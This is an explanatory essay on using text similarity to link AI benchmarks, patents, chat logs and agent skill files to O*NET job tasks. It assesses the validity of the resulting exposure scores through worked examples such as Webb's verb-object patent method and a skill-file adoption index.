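# Text similarity as a way to link AI evaluations to real-world tasks: when it is valid

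## What matching evaluations to tasks by text is meant to show

Researchers who study how AI affects work have two bodies of evidence that are not directly connected. One concerns AI systems, and much of it comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises with a rule for scoring the answers. The other concerns jobs and consists largely of written lists of what workers do. Nobody has tested every system on every job task, so researchers often compare the texts instead. When the wording of a benchmark, a patent or a record of chatbot use resembles the wording of a job task, they record a match and treat the AI-related text as evidence about that task. This method takes little work and can cover a whole economy, but a close match may not show that an AI system can do the task.

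A hypothetical benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions on contract law. Each gives a clause and a few facts and asks whether the clause binds the parties. A purchasing manager's task list includes "negotiate contracts with suppliers". Most comparison methods would rate the two texts as similar, since both concern contracts, parties and terms. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, what can we conclude about its ability to negotiate a contract?

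A model's 90% score on a benchmark of questions about contract clauses is probably some evidence of how well it would negotiate a contract. A negotiator who misreads what a clause commits the firm to will do badly, and this model seems unlikely to misread many. But negotiating also means finding out what the other side will give up, deciding what to concede and when, and keeping track of a draft through weeks of changes. The benchmark's questions don't require any of this. The 90% is the share of questions the model answered correctly, and matching the benchmark to the task by text doesn't make it the probability of getting a good contract.

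### The terms, and how O*NET is built

The benchmark's description, or any one of its questions, is a *capability statement*, a text that someone treats as describing what an AI system can do. Patent titles, lists of abilities and records of use can also be capability statements. The line about suppliers is a *task description*. A *link* is a recorded match between a capability statement and a task description. Researchers make links by counting shared words, comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text), or asking a language model which tasks a text belongs to.

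The links are used to calculate two kinds of number. *Coverage* is the share of tasks or work activities linked to at least one benchmark. An *exposure score* is meant to measure how much AI bears on a task or an occupation. If purchasing managers had 20 tasks, and 12 of them were linked to something AI can supposedly do, one simple exposure score would be 0.6, even if every AI system failed all 12 tasks.

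Task descriptions usually come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Release 31.0, from August 2026, lists 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements. Each statement belongs to a particular occupation, which makes occupations awkward to compare, so O*NET also sorts work into activities that span occupations. There are 2,087 detailed work activities and 332 intermediate ones, and *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 41 general ones. According to O*NET's *DWA Reference*, each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to exactly one general activity. For example, the detailed activity "Advise others on health and safety issues" falls under the intermediate activity "Advise others on workplace health or safety issues", which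 falls under the general activity "Providing Consultation and Advice to Others".

The database also holds 24,087 connections between task statements and detailed activities, or between 11 and 12 per detailed activity on average. A match to one task statement applies to one occupation, while a match to a detailed activity applies to every task under it, perhaps in a dozen jobs. A match to a general activity applies to many more tasks, even though its wording can be as loose as "getting information".

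### How personnel testing ties a test to a job

Employers have long faced a version of the same problem, since a hiring test rarely samples the whole job. Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, describe the standard procedure in an OECD chapter on comparing AI with human capabilities. The test developer first analyses the job to identify its tasks, then infers the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics a worker needs to do them. The developer then writes test items that target those characteristics, and afterwards gathers data on whether the test results support conclusions about behaviour on the job. Dorsey and Oppler consider a result valid only to the extent that it supports those conclusions.

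Text matching skips the middle of this procedure. It compares the wording of the test directly with the wording of the task, so nobody has to write down what the task requires or check that the test requires it too.

Dorsey and Oppler also describe a trade-off that affects any method of linking evaluations to work. Items from a professional certification exam are close to the job but provide little information about other jobs. At 160 items for each of about 1,000 occupations, experts would also have to judge whether AI could answer each of 160,000 items. General abilities require far fewer judgements and apply to more occupations, but provide less information about any one of them. Dorsey and Oppler propose sampling 16 or 23 occupations, collecting expert judgements at several levels of detail, and checking whether the general judgements lead to the same conclusions as the specific ones.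 They warn that even then, agreement among the experts would not establish validity. Someone would have to compare the judgements with how AI systems carry out the activities in those occupations. That warning applies at least as strongly to a similarity score, which may involve no expert.

### The chain of inferences behind a link

For the 90% on contract law to tell us about negotiating in a real firm, five things have to hold:

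1. The capability statement describes what the benchmark tested.
2. Texts that resemble each other concern the same subject.
3. Work on the same subject makes the same demands.
4. Where the demands are the same, a system succeeds about equally often.
5. Success in a test carries over to success in use.

Each can fail while the other four hold.

Matching by text relies on benchmark descriptions, which are often imprecise and sometimes wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. BBQ-accuracy, which its makers present as a measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Someone who used its label to match it to the task of checking hiring decisions for fairness may have matched that task to a reasoning test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review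 by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

Tasks on different subjects can also have similar wording. "Executing a contract" and "executing a program" share a verb but describe different activities. Conversely, related tasks can have no words in common, as with "agree prices with vendors" and "contract negotiation".

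The contract example fails at the step from subject to demands. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the general difficulty using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that the same observations fit many different generalisations. A run of correct answers to legal questions fits "reasons well about law", but it fits "answers legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text" and "recognises patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources" equally well. No result on the benchmark can show which description is right, and more questions of the same kind may not either. The descriptions imply different performance when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current authority. *Measurement to Meaning*, a 2025 paper by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, raises the same doubt about mathematics, where a high score might reflect broad reasoning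 or only skill at maths tests.

Exams for people can omit many relevant abilities. A candidate who knows contract law can usually also hold a conversation and remember last week's meeting, so the examiner need not test for either. No similar body of experience shows what other abilities a model's score implies. Dorsey and Oppler add that even for people, tests of knowledge and ability cover only what a worker "can do"; what the worker "will do" depends on motivation, personality and tolerance of stress.

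Even if an evaluation and a task make the same demands, success on them may differ, because results depend partly on the form of the test. Desai and colleagues found cases in which benchmarks with the same scoring format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Success can also be measured in more than one way. Somerstep and colleagues tested an agent built on the model Kimi-k2.5 in simulated workplace scenarios based on O*NET tasks. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the intended workflow but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Readers told that the agent "does well" at these tasks need to know which measure was used.

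Going from test to use raises its own problems, which Reynolds illustrates with legal research. A model might answer 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers might catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product built on it, while the product's search still misses a controlling case on 20% of requests. If the lawyers don't check for missing cases, one in five final memos will be defective. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds reports, then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of the main products.

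A subtler failure can occur even when two studies cover the same systems and the same requests. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or sound), and Z the state of the memo after a lawyer's review. Reynolds writes the probability of a given final result as

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

For each possible state of the draft, the formula multiplies the chance that a system with a given score produces it by the chance of the final result given both the draft and the score, then adds up the products. A study of how well lawyers review drafts will usually supply only P(Z | D), the chance of the final result given the draft, with all the systems pooled. That figure is safe to use in the formula if the score carries no further information about review once the state of the draft is fixed.

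A hypothetical example shows what happens otherwise. Two systems each draft 100 memos. The low-scoring system produces 40 defective drafts and the high-scoring system produces 10. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that reviewers will miss 4 bad memos from the low-scoring system and 1 from the high-scoring system. But the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which reviewers usually spot, so they catch 39 of its 40 defective drafts. The high-scoring system mostly omits a case that nobody thinks to look for, so they catch only 6 of its 10. The low-scoring system therefore ends with 1 bad memo and the high-scoring system with 4, the reverse of the predicted order, even though each study was accurate.

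### What someone might claim on the strength of a link

How much of the chain has to hold depends on the claim, and people make at least three claims with the same links.

The most modest claim is that tests cover a field of work. This requires little more than accurate descriptions and matching subjects. On this basis, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal work, which it estimates is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3% of the examples in 43 agent benchmarks. Such figures help in deciding what to test next, but they don't measure how well any system performs, because a benchmark adds the same coverage whether every model passes it or every model fails it.

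A claim that a system can do a task requires that the evaluation's demands match the task's and that success on the evaluation carry over to the task. Records of people using the system for that task do not establish this either. Somerstep and colleagues sort several hundred thousand chats into O*NET tasks, but they point out that sorting does not measure performance, because the users may have been exploring, taking partial help, or supervising every step.

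A claim that deployment will have some effect, such as hours saved, jobs lost or a new danger, needs the whole chain and also a comparison with what would have happened without the AI. A model could negotiate supplier contracts very well and still have no effect at a firm where contracts take two months to be signed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates two questions: whether access to AI caused the difference in a trial, and whether the result extends to other people, tasks, organisations and versions of the system.

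Exposure scores make it easy to confuse these claims. When a score built from links about subject matter appears beside an occupation's name in a table, readers can mistake it for the share of the job that AI can do or will take over.

### Ways to check a link

Personnel testing has names for the checks that could prevent that shift. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General standards for validity studies* (2008), part of US guidelines on employee selection that date from 1978, lets employers rely on content, construct or criterion-related validity studies. Writers on AI evaluation have adopted these terms.

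A test has content validity if it covers what the work involves. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames this as whether an evaluation covers its full subject or only a part that is easy to measure. To check the contract benchmark, one would list what negotiators do and mark which items the questions address. A text match does only part of this, because it finds overlap without identifying what is missing. A stable score doesn't establish coverage either. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, a benchmark can give the same result every time and still leave out much of its subject.

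Another check, part of construct validity, is whether scores agree more with other measures of the same thing than with measures of different things. For benchmarks, this usually means checking how similarly they rank the same models. Desai and colleagues found that agreement was often weak among safety benchmarks that shared a concept. Among capability benchmarks, it was often as strong across concepts as within them, so "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not name separable things. If so, a link that depends on the difference between those two labels has little support. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this check is limited because few if any benchmarks have been validated, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be faulty.

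The most direct check, criterion-related validity, is whether scores predict an independent *criterion*, an outcome measured separately. For example, a dozen models could negotiate the same set of simulated supply contracts, and experienced buyers could grade the results without seeing the benchmark scores. The comparison would show whether the models that did better on the law questions also got better contracts. This check requires several models. Reynolds notes that a firm which tests a single fixed system on its own work may learn whether to use that system, but the benchmark score is then the same for every request and cannot explain which ones fail. The criterion must also be independent of the scores it is used to check. Two exposure scores that both start from O*NET task statements can agree because they share the statements and any mistakes in them, even if neither has been checked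 against results from the work itself.

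## Choosing the capability text and the task text

When AI is linked to work by comparing texts, the choice of texts limits what a link can show. The task "prepare sales reports" might match both a patent, which describes an inventor's plan, and a chatbot conversation, which records a user's request.

### What each kind of capability text is evidence of

A patent is good evidence of what its inventors were trying to do, but weaker evidence that the invention works. In many countries, an applicant can get a patent without building the invention or showing that it works, as the legal scholars Janet Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette explain in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Yes, you can patent an invention that doesn't exist* (2019). For *Prophetic Patents* (2018), Freilich examined over 2 million US patents and applications in biology and chemistry and found that at least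 17% of the experiments in them were fictional. The share in AI patents may differ. A working invention may also never reach a workplace. In *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia point out that firms take out some patents only to defend against or attack competitors, and protect other inventions through secrecy. Their dataset of 24,758 AI patents ends in 2022, and they acknowledge that it misses large language models.

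A list of AI abilities, with entries like "speech recognition", records what its author believes AI can do. The entries are usually broad. Septiandri and colleagues give the example of "information ordering", which covers both designing a complex database and alphabetizing a library's files. A benchmark question is more specific, but it shows only what somebody asked a model.

Conversation logs show what people tried to do with a system, but they cover only people who chose that product. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) classified about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024, separating the user's goal from the AI's action. In 40% of the conversations, the two had no work activity in common. For example, if someone asks how to fix a jammed printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, and the chatbot's action is to explain something. A researcher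 who matches the goal to a repair task and treats the match as AI capability credits the chatbot with a repair that the user has to do.

A newer source is the skill file, which holds instructions for an AI agent. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 of these files from public GitHub repositories. Each has a short description, which the agent compares with its current task to decide whether to load the instructions. The files show what developers configured, but nobody has to check that a skill works before publishing it, and 50.5% of the files are exact copies of others in the collection.

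Some skills make an agent perform worse. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested three agent setups with skills that people had curated, and pass rates rose by 18 to 25 percentage points. When the agents wrote their own skills first, pass rates fell 8 to 12 points below those of the same setups with no skills. An agent with a skill file called "reconcile accounts" may therefore reconcile accounts badly.

### Similarity takes no account of the score

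Even with a perfect capability text, a similarity score doesn't measure how well a model performs, because the score depends only on the two texts and neither includes the model's results.

Suppose a benchmark tests whether models can find errors in supplier invoices, and the task description is "check invoices against purchase orders". An embedding model gives the two texts a cosine similarity of 0.74. Model A scores 20% on the benchmark and Model B scores 90%, but the similarity is 0.74 for both because it is computed only from the texts, not from any model's results.

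It's tempting to fix this by multiplying the similarity by the score. That gives 0.15 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B, which looks sensible until a second benchmark comes in:

| Benchmark | Similarity to the invoice task | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in invoices | 0.74 | 20% | 90% |
| Writing emails to suppliers | 0.62 | 95% | 70% |

Multiplying a model's benchmark score by the cosine similarity fails because a cosine of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the skill carries over. If each model is credited with its best product, Model A gets 0.59, from the email benchmark, and Model B gets 0.67. They appear about equally good at checking invoices, but A misses the errors four times in five. It is safer to record the link and the score separately, and to decide whether the link is good enough before looking at the score.

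Benchmark scores depend on the settings and the definition of success as well as the model. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tested agents with and without skills on several benchmarks, including τ³. With skills and the lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Luna passed 21.6% of the τ³ tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 50.8%. GPT-6 Luna passed 38.9% without skills at maximum effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort passed only 7 of 97 tasks in every trial, with or without skills. The text similarity between τ³ and a job task would have been the same in all these runs, so each score should be recorded with the model, the settings and the definition of success.

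Tomlinson and colleagues show one way to combine a link with a separate measure of success. They score an occupation by adding up its work activities:

applicability = Σ_j 1[f_j ≥ 0.0005] × c_j × s_j × w_j

f_j is activity j's share of Copilot use, and the bracketed term is 1 if that share is at least 0.05% and 0 otherwise. The completion rate c_j is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI completed the user's task. s_j is the share of those conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w_j is the activity's importance to the occupation. If s_j is 0.5 and w_j is 0.1, an activity with a 20% completion rate adds 0.01 and one with a 90% rate adds 0.045.

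Tomlinson and colleagues use cosine similarity only to rank the possible activities before a language model judges each match, so it doesn't appear in this product. Their weak point is the completion rate c_j, which also comes from a language model's judgement. In a check on other conversations, even human judges agreed only weakly about whether the AI had completed the task. The rate also describes Copilot as of 2024, so it has to be measured again for a newer model.

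### Patent titles or abstracts

Researchers who use patents also have to decide how much of each patent to compare. Michael Webb looks for verb–noun pairs that patents share with job tasks. He takes the patents' pairs from their titles because abstracts are full of technical detail. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) uses titles for the same reason. The abstract of a patent for diagnosing disease might include "receive data" and "store result", and either pair could match a clerk's work.

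Septiandri and colleagues use the abstract as well as the title, because a title is often too general to mention any particular task. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) also uses abstracts, and *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) describes comparing the full text.

One of Septiandri and colleagues' own examples appears to include a false match caused by similar wording. Their method matches a patent on planning radiotherapy to a radiation therapist's task of giving prescribed doses, with a similarity of 0.833. It also matches the patent, at 0.802, to a task of substance abuse counsellors, "Develop client treatment plans based on research, clinical experience, and client histories". A system that plans radiation doses has little to offer someone treating addiction, though Septiandri and colleagues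 present the second match as a strength, since one patent can apply to several sectors. The match may come from the patent's abstract, which describes learning from the treatment plans of past patients and so sounds like counselling. The title may also contribute, since it contains "treatment planning".

One study compared 100 tasks with closely related abstracts, first using the whole abstract and then each of its sentences. The whole abstract had the higher similarity for 99 of the 100 tasks, and the study concluded that whole abstracts give better matches than single sentences. But all 100 pairs were good matches to begin with. If longer texts also raise the similarity of bad pairs, such as radiotherapy and counselling, the higher scores don't help distinguish good matches from bad ones.

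Short texts may work better for methods that count word pairs, because these can treat every stray pair as a match. An embedding blends the whole text and can use the context, so it may suit longer texts. Researchers could test this by matching the same patents with both short and longer texts, then asking people to judge the links without telling them which text produced each one.

### Tasks, activities and what their wording omits

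Many O*NET task statements describe several tasks at once. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies". A description of ordering software might match this statement well, but the link doesn't show that the match covers only acquiring supplies, and an exposure score will usually count the whole task.

The statements also leave out much of what makes work hard. One task of air traffic controllers is "Determine the timing or procedures for flight vector changes". This omits how quickly the controller must decide, which instruments are available, how far apart the aircraft must stay, and what happens after a mistake. A planning exercise with no time limit and no aircraft could match it closely. O*NET collects data on work context, but only for the occupation as a whole, so a comparison of task statements ignores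 it. Most statements also omit the occupation's name. Adding it would probably help with cases like the counsellors, whose statement contains nothing to rule out cancer treatment.

A researcher can also match to the broader work activities instead of tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues chose the intermediate activities to identify abilities that apply across jobs. However, one activity can include both physical and non-physical tasks. A chatbot can't do the physical part, so they have to give such activities less weight when they score what the AI itself did.

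O*NET also doesn't always group activities by what they require. Cai and colleagues found inspection work under three different general activities. "Disassemble equipment to inspect for deficiencies" is listed under handling and moving objects, so linking an inspection benchmark to the general activity for inspecting equipment would leave that task out. For most purposes it seems better to match at the level of tasks or detailed activities and aggregate the results afterwards, because a link to a general activity can't be broken down into tasks later.

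### Splitting tasks into atomic activities

Cai and colleagues tried to solve the problem of composite statements by reorganising the whole O*NET database. They took 20,950 items, including tasks and detailed, intermediate and general work activities. A language model broke these into 40,825 verb–object pairs, of which 15,989 were distinct. They call these pairs *atomic activities*. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" becomes three atomic activities.

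They then used WordNet, a database of word meanings, and a lot of human editing to arrange the atomic activities in an ontology, a hierarchy that runs from general to specific. The ontology separates the "make" in "make timing charts" from the "make" in "make customers feel welcome", which word matching often fails to do.

Splitting a composite task lets a link point to one part of it, but also removes context. "Store supplies" could refer to vaccines or printer paper, whereas the original statement at least belonged to an occupation.

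The ontology depends on a bolder assumption, which Cai and colleagues call inheritance. They assume that if AI can be used for a general activity such as writing, it can probably be used for more specialised kinds of writing too. They allow exceptions, such as deeply personal love letters. They classified 13,275 AI applications into the tree to find out where AI is already in use.

Cai and colleagues' own data give the assumption mixed support. One branch, activities that involve creating information, holds 18% of all the applications, but only 99 of its 222 atomic activities have any. If inheritance held, AI should be useful for most of the other 123. They suggest that the technology may not be good enough for some of these, that others may not be worth the money, and that developers may have overlooked the rest. All three explanations are plausible, but together they can account for any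 gap, so counts of applications can't show that the assumption is wrong.

Measured success is a better test, and the Copilot data provide a rough one. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot did well at writing and worse at generating images and analysing data. Cai and colleagues put all three under "Create information", so in 2024 success at one specialised activity did not carry over to related ones. These results are old, especially for image generation. Still, generating images is one of the three activities with the most applications in the ontology, which suggests that the number of products is a poor guide to how well they work.

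Inheritance through the tree can also mislead, because Cai and colleagues estimate a general activity's suitability for AI partly from its specialised forms, then apply that estimate to other specialised forms. Under "Dress" they list dressing mannequins for shop displays and dressing patients who can't dress themselves. A robot that dresses mannequins would raise the estimate for dressing in general, and therefore for dressing patients, even though a patient, unlike a mannequin, can fall or be in pain. Cai and colleagues leave testing their predictions to future work. Until someone tests them, inheritance is best used to decide what to test next.

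### Matching agent skill files to tasks

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used the GitHub skill files to measure which work people have handed over to AI agents. They argue that writing a skill shows more commitment than a chat because it takes effort. They removed files from the original 3.8 million if the text was missing or the description was non-English or under 100 characters. They also removed duplicate descriptions and any that GPT-4o-mini judged unrelated to work, which left 887,568 skills.

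The Agentic Adoption Index is based on comparing every skill description with each of 17,951 O*NET task statements, nearly 16 billion pairs, using a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A task's score is its average cosine similarity to all the skills. An occupation's index is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. The index runs from 0.04 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons to 0.19 for computer programmers.

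The averaging changes what the index measures. The embeddings all have length 1, so a task's average similarity to the skills can be written

(1/n) Σ_s v_t · v_s = v_t · v̄

where v_t is the task's embedding, v_s is a skill's, n is the number of skills and v̄ is the average of all the skill embeddings. The score is therefore the task's closeness to one average skill description. It barely registers whether anyone has built a skill for that task. If 5,000 skills fitted a task almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.1, its score would rise by less than 0.005. A task with no skill of its own can score well if its wording is typical of skill descriptions in general. This may be why industrial production managers (0.171) rank just above web developers (0.169), which is hard to believe of software on GitHub.

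The first of Lee and colleagues' three main findings is that the index has little to do with older predictions of which jobs computers would take over. They compared the top half of occupations on the index with those that Frey and Osborne had rated as high-risk in 2017. The overlap was 0.33, meaning that a third of the occupations in either group were in both. If the high-risk group also contains about half of all occupations, chance alone would produce about that much overlap, so the two measures look unrelated rather than opposed.

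They also found that the index's ranking of occupations correlates more strongly with a measure of what AI could learn to do (a rank correlation of 0.56) than with a measure of actual Claude use (0.26). They infer that people build agents only where the technology can do the work reliably. The skill files can't support that inference because they contain no results, and *SkillsBench* shows that a skill can lower an agent's pass rate. A simpler explanation is that tasks described in the language of information work score highly on both the index and the measure of what AI could learn to do.

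The index rises with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, and falls with pay in those that require a master's or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly educated professionals may be unable or unwilling to specify their work in advance. The wording of the tasks may also explain some of this pattern. Five of the twenty lowest-scoring occupations are kinds of dentist, surgeon, podiatrist or dermatologist, whose tasks concern teeth, feet and skin.

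The results were similar with another embedding model and with about 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace, so they are less likely to depend on one model or one website. But repeating the same averaging can't show that the average measures delegation. The index is best read as a ranking of occupations by how closely the language of their tasks resembles the language of published skills. A score of 0.19 doesn't mean that programmers have delegated 19% of their work. The score also doesn't show who uses the skills, since a software developer can write one for dental billing that no dentist adopts. And because Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, a skill that thousands of people copied counts no more than one that its author abandoned. Counting the skills that closely fit each task would be closer to measuring delegation, and running them on the task would show whether they work.

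## Matching by shared words

The most direct way to compare a capability text with a task description is to count the words they share. Single words are poor evidence, because words like "data" and "system" appear in patents and job tasks of every kind. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, instead counts verb-object pairs. A pair like "diagnose disease" is more specific than either word alone and could come from a patent title or a doctor's task list. The method needs no expert opinion about what AI can do, and its errors are easy to find because anyone can redo it by hand for a single job.

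### From patent titles to an occupation's score

Webb first identifies AI patents as those whose title or abstract contains "neural network", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning", "unsupervised learning" or "generative model". If an inventor filed the same invention in several countries, Webb keeps only the earliest document. A database from October 2017 yields 16,485 AI patents. A search for "robot" finds another 114,496, and a longer rule for software finds about 1.4 million.

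These keywords determine what the score can pick up. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that they may miss relevant technologies and include patents that have little to do with AI. A patent on drafting letters with a "language model" falls outside the sample unless it also contains one of the six phrases.

Next, a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, finds each verb in the titles and its direct object. Webb reduces both words to their dictionary forms, so "Device for forecasting total power demand" gives the pair (forecast, demand). Titles without a verb give no pairs. One of Webb's examples ends in "voice recognition method" and adds no pair because "recognition" is a noun. The 16,485 patents yield only 8,264 pairs, so at least about half of the patents contribute nothing to the scores.

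Patents and job tasks also differ in how specific their nouns are. To match a patent about mammals with a task about animals, Webb replaces each noun with a broader category from WordNet and leaves the verbs unchanged. In WordNet's hierarchy, an economist is a social scientist, then a scientist, then a person, and so on up to "entity". Higher-numbered levels are more specific, and Webb groups the nouns at level 3. Grouping at level 5 would lose more than a quarter of the pairs in O*NET tasks, because the nouns in those pairs are more general than level 5.

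Each pair then gets a score equal to its relative frequency in the patent titles:

rf_c = f_c / Σ_{c′ ∈ C} f_{c′}

Here c is a verb paired with a noun category, f_c is the number of times that pair occurs in the titles, and C is the set of all such pairs in the titles. If "diagnose" with a noun like "condition" makes up 0.1% of the pairs in AI patents, any task containing that pair gets 0.001 for it. To save computing time, Webb keeps only the most common pairs, which together account for 80% of all occurrences. For AI, that leaves about 1,000 different pairs.

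The last step averages the scores over the occupation:

Exposure_i = Σ_{k ∈ K_i} (w_k × Σ_{c ∈ S_k} rf_c) / Σ_{k ∈ K_i} (w_k × |S_k|)

K_i is the set of tasks in occupation i, S_k is the set of pairs in task k, and |S_k| is the number of those pairs. The weight w_k combines O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant task k is, scaled so that an occupation's weights sum to one. The numerator adds up the scores of all the pairs, each multiplied by its task's weight. The denominator adds up each task's weight once per pair, so the result is a weighted average over pairs.

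### A worked example

Precision agriculture technicians use sensors and geographic data to help farmers manage their fields. Webb gives the figures for six of their 22 tasks, shortened here:

| Task | Weight | Pairs, with scores × 100 | Weight × sum of scores | Weight × number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop soil sampling grids or identify sampling sites | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050; identify site 0.234; test characteristic 0.084 | 0.018 | 0.150 |
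| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| Analyse geospatial data on soil, terrain or weather | 0.048 | analyze data 0.469; determine implication 0.837 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Reduce the environmental impact of farming | 0.048 | apply information 0.000; reduce impact 0.151 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
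| Identify areas that need pesticide | 0.038 | identify area 0.234; analyze data 0.469; determine movement 0.502 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Total | 0.278 | | 0.134 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.134 by 0.550 gives about 0.244. The scores in the table are multiplied by 100, so the average pair in these tasks matches about 0.244% of the pairs in AI patent titles, or one in 410. The occupation's full score also depends on the other 16 tasks.

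The 0.244 measures how often inventors wrote patent titles like these tasks, and it would be the same if all their inventions had failed. It is also based on few patents. The highest score in the table, 0.837 for "determine implication", corresponds to only about 70 of the 8,264 pairs.

The table also shows that some detail is lost. "Install, calibrate, or maintain sensors" gives only (maintain, sensor), so a patent on calibrating sensors couldn't match this task, however well the invention worked. "Identify site" and "identify area" have the same score, presumably because WordNet puts sites and areas in one category. The score therefore treats choosing where to take a soil sample and finding the part of a field with an insect problem as the same activity.

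Averaging over pairs also gives more influence to tasks with longer descriptions. The sampling task has 18% of the six tasks' total weight but 27% of the weight in the average, because its description contains three verbs with objects. Averaging within each task first would give about 0.203 for the six tasks instead of 0.244, a difference that comes from how O*NET phrased the tasks.

### Checking the scores for lawyers

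Webb compared the results for lawyers with a study by Remus and Levy, who interviewed legal technology developers, computer scientists and lawyers, and rated the likely effect of automation on each kind of legal work as light, moderate or strong. Webb could match eight of their categories to O*NET tasks with word pairs. He treated a score of zero as a prediction of "light" and any positive score as a prediction of "moderate". The method got seven of the eight categories right, and its accuracy was 95.4% when categories were weighted by the hours law firms bill for them.

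That figure is less impressive than it looks. Predicting "light" every time would have been right for six of the eight categories and about 64% of the hours. The improvement over that baseline comes entirely from "legal analysis and strategy", a large category with a small positive score.

The comparison also leaves out document review, the only category that Remus and Levy rated "strong". The nearest word pair in the O*NET tasks, "review documents", has a score of zero. Webb assigned it to document drafting because the O*NET task mentions wills, deeds and leases. Counting it as document review too would have lowered the result to seven of nine categories and about 92% of the hours, and the method would have missed the work that experts thought most exposed. Webb acknowledges that assigning the pair to document review would lower the accuracy, and attributes the problem to wording. AI patents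 for this work existed, but their titles described "providing electronic discovery", the legal term for finding and handing over documents in a lawsuit, and the method has no rule that connects this phrase to "review documents".

Both sources also date from about 2017. They agreed that AI would barely affect legal writing, which Webb's method scores at zero. Language models now routinely draft legal documents, so the agreement shows that the word pairs reflected expert opinion at the time, but it did not test what AI would be able to do.

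A second check compared the software scores with the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane's argument that computers replace routine work and complement non-routine mental work. Consistent with this, occupations with more routine work tended to have higher software scores, and those with more non-routine mental work tended to have lower ones. But the relationships were weak, and each of the four regressions explained between 3% and 12% of the variation.

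### The test against past automation

Employment data provide a more independent check. In the January 2020 revision of the paper, Webb applied the method to industrial robots and software, which had been around long enough to affect jobs. Webb tested whether occupations whose tasks resemble robot or software patents did worse between 1980 and 2010 than other occupations in the same industries.

Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with a 9 to 18% fall in an occupation's share of employment, depending on the specification. For software, the fall was 7 to 11%. Wages also declined in the more exposed occupations.

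These results are the best evidence for the method, because nobody used employment data to build the scores. They suggest that, across hundreds of occupations, shared verbs and nouns carry some information about where a technology will be used. But the results are only associations. Factory jobs that resemble robot patents may also have moved abroad, and a regression can control only for measured causes. Webb cautions that exposure doesn't measure adoption, and that the scores show where some effect is likely but don't predict job losses.

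Demand for workers can rise even if a technology takes over part of their job. Suppose software cuts an optician's eye test from an hour to 40 minutes. At 100 tests a week, the work falls from 100 hours to about 67. But if the test also gets cheaper and customers ask for more than 150 a week, opticians will work more hours than before. Faster measurement could also leave them more time for the parts of the job that customers value most. Webb gives astronomers as an example of workers whose high AI score probably reflects a useful tool rather than a replacement.

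The score also can't measure indirect effects. Cars reduced demand for horse breeders without automating any of their tasks, so comparing car patents with a breeder's task list would not have predicted the decline.

The dates are also a problem. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution*, a 2021 study by Meindl, Frank and Mendonça, points out that Webb used task descriptions from 2017 to study changes that began decades earlier. If computers had taken over a bank clerk's sums by 1995, the 2017 description might leave those sums out, and the job would then look less exposed than it had been.

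Kogan and colleagues later compared patents with occupations using embeddings and also found a negative relationship with employment, so the historical pattern doesn't depend on word pairs alone. Extending it to AI is riskier because Webb predicts AI's effects from the relationships estimated for robots and software, which assumes that AI will affect exposed jobs in the same way. Webb's AI score may also measure something different from newer exposure indices, since *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) found that it shares almost no common factor with them.

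### Giving rare words more weight

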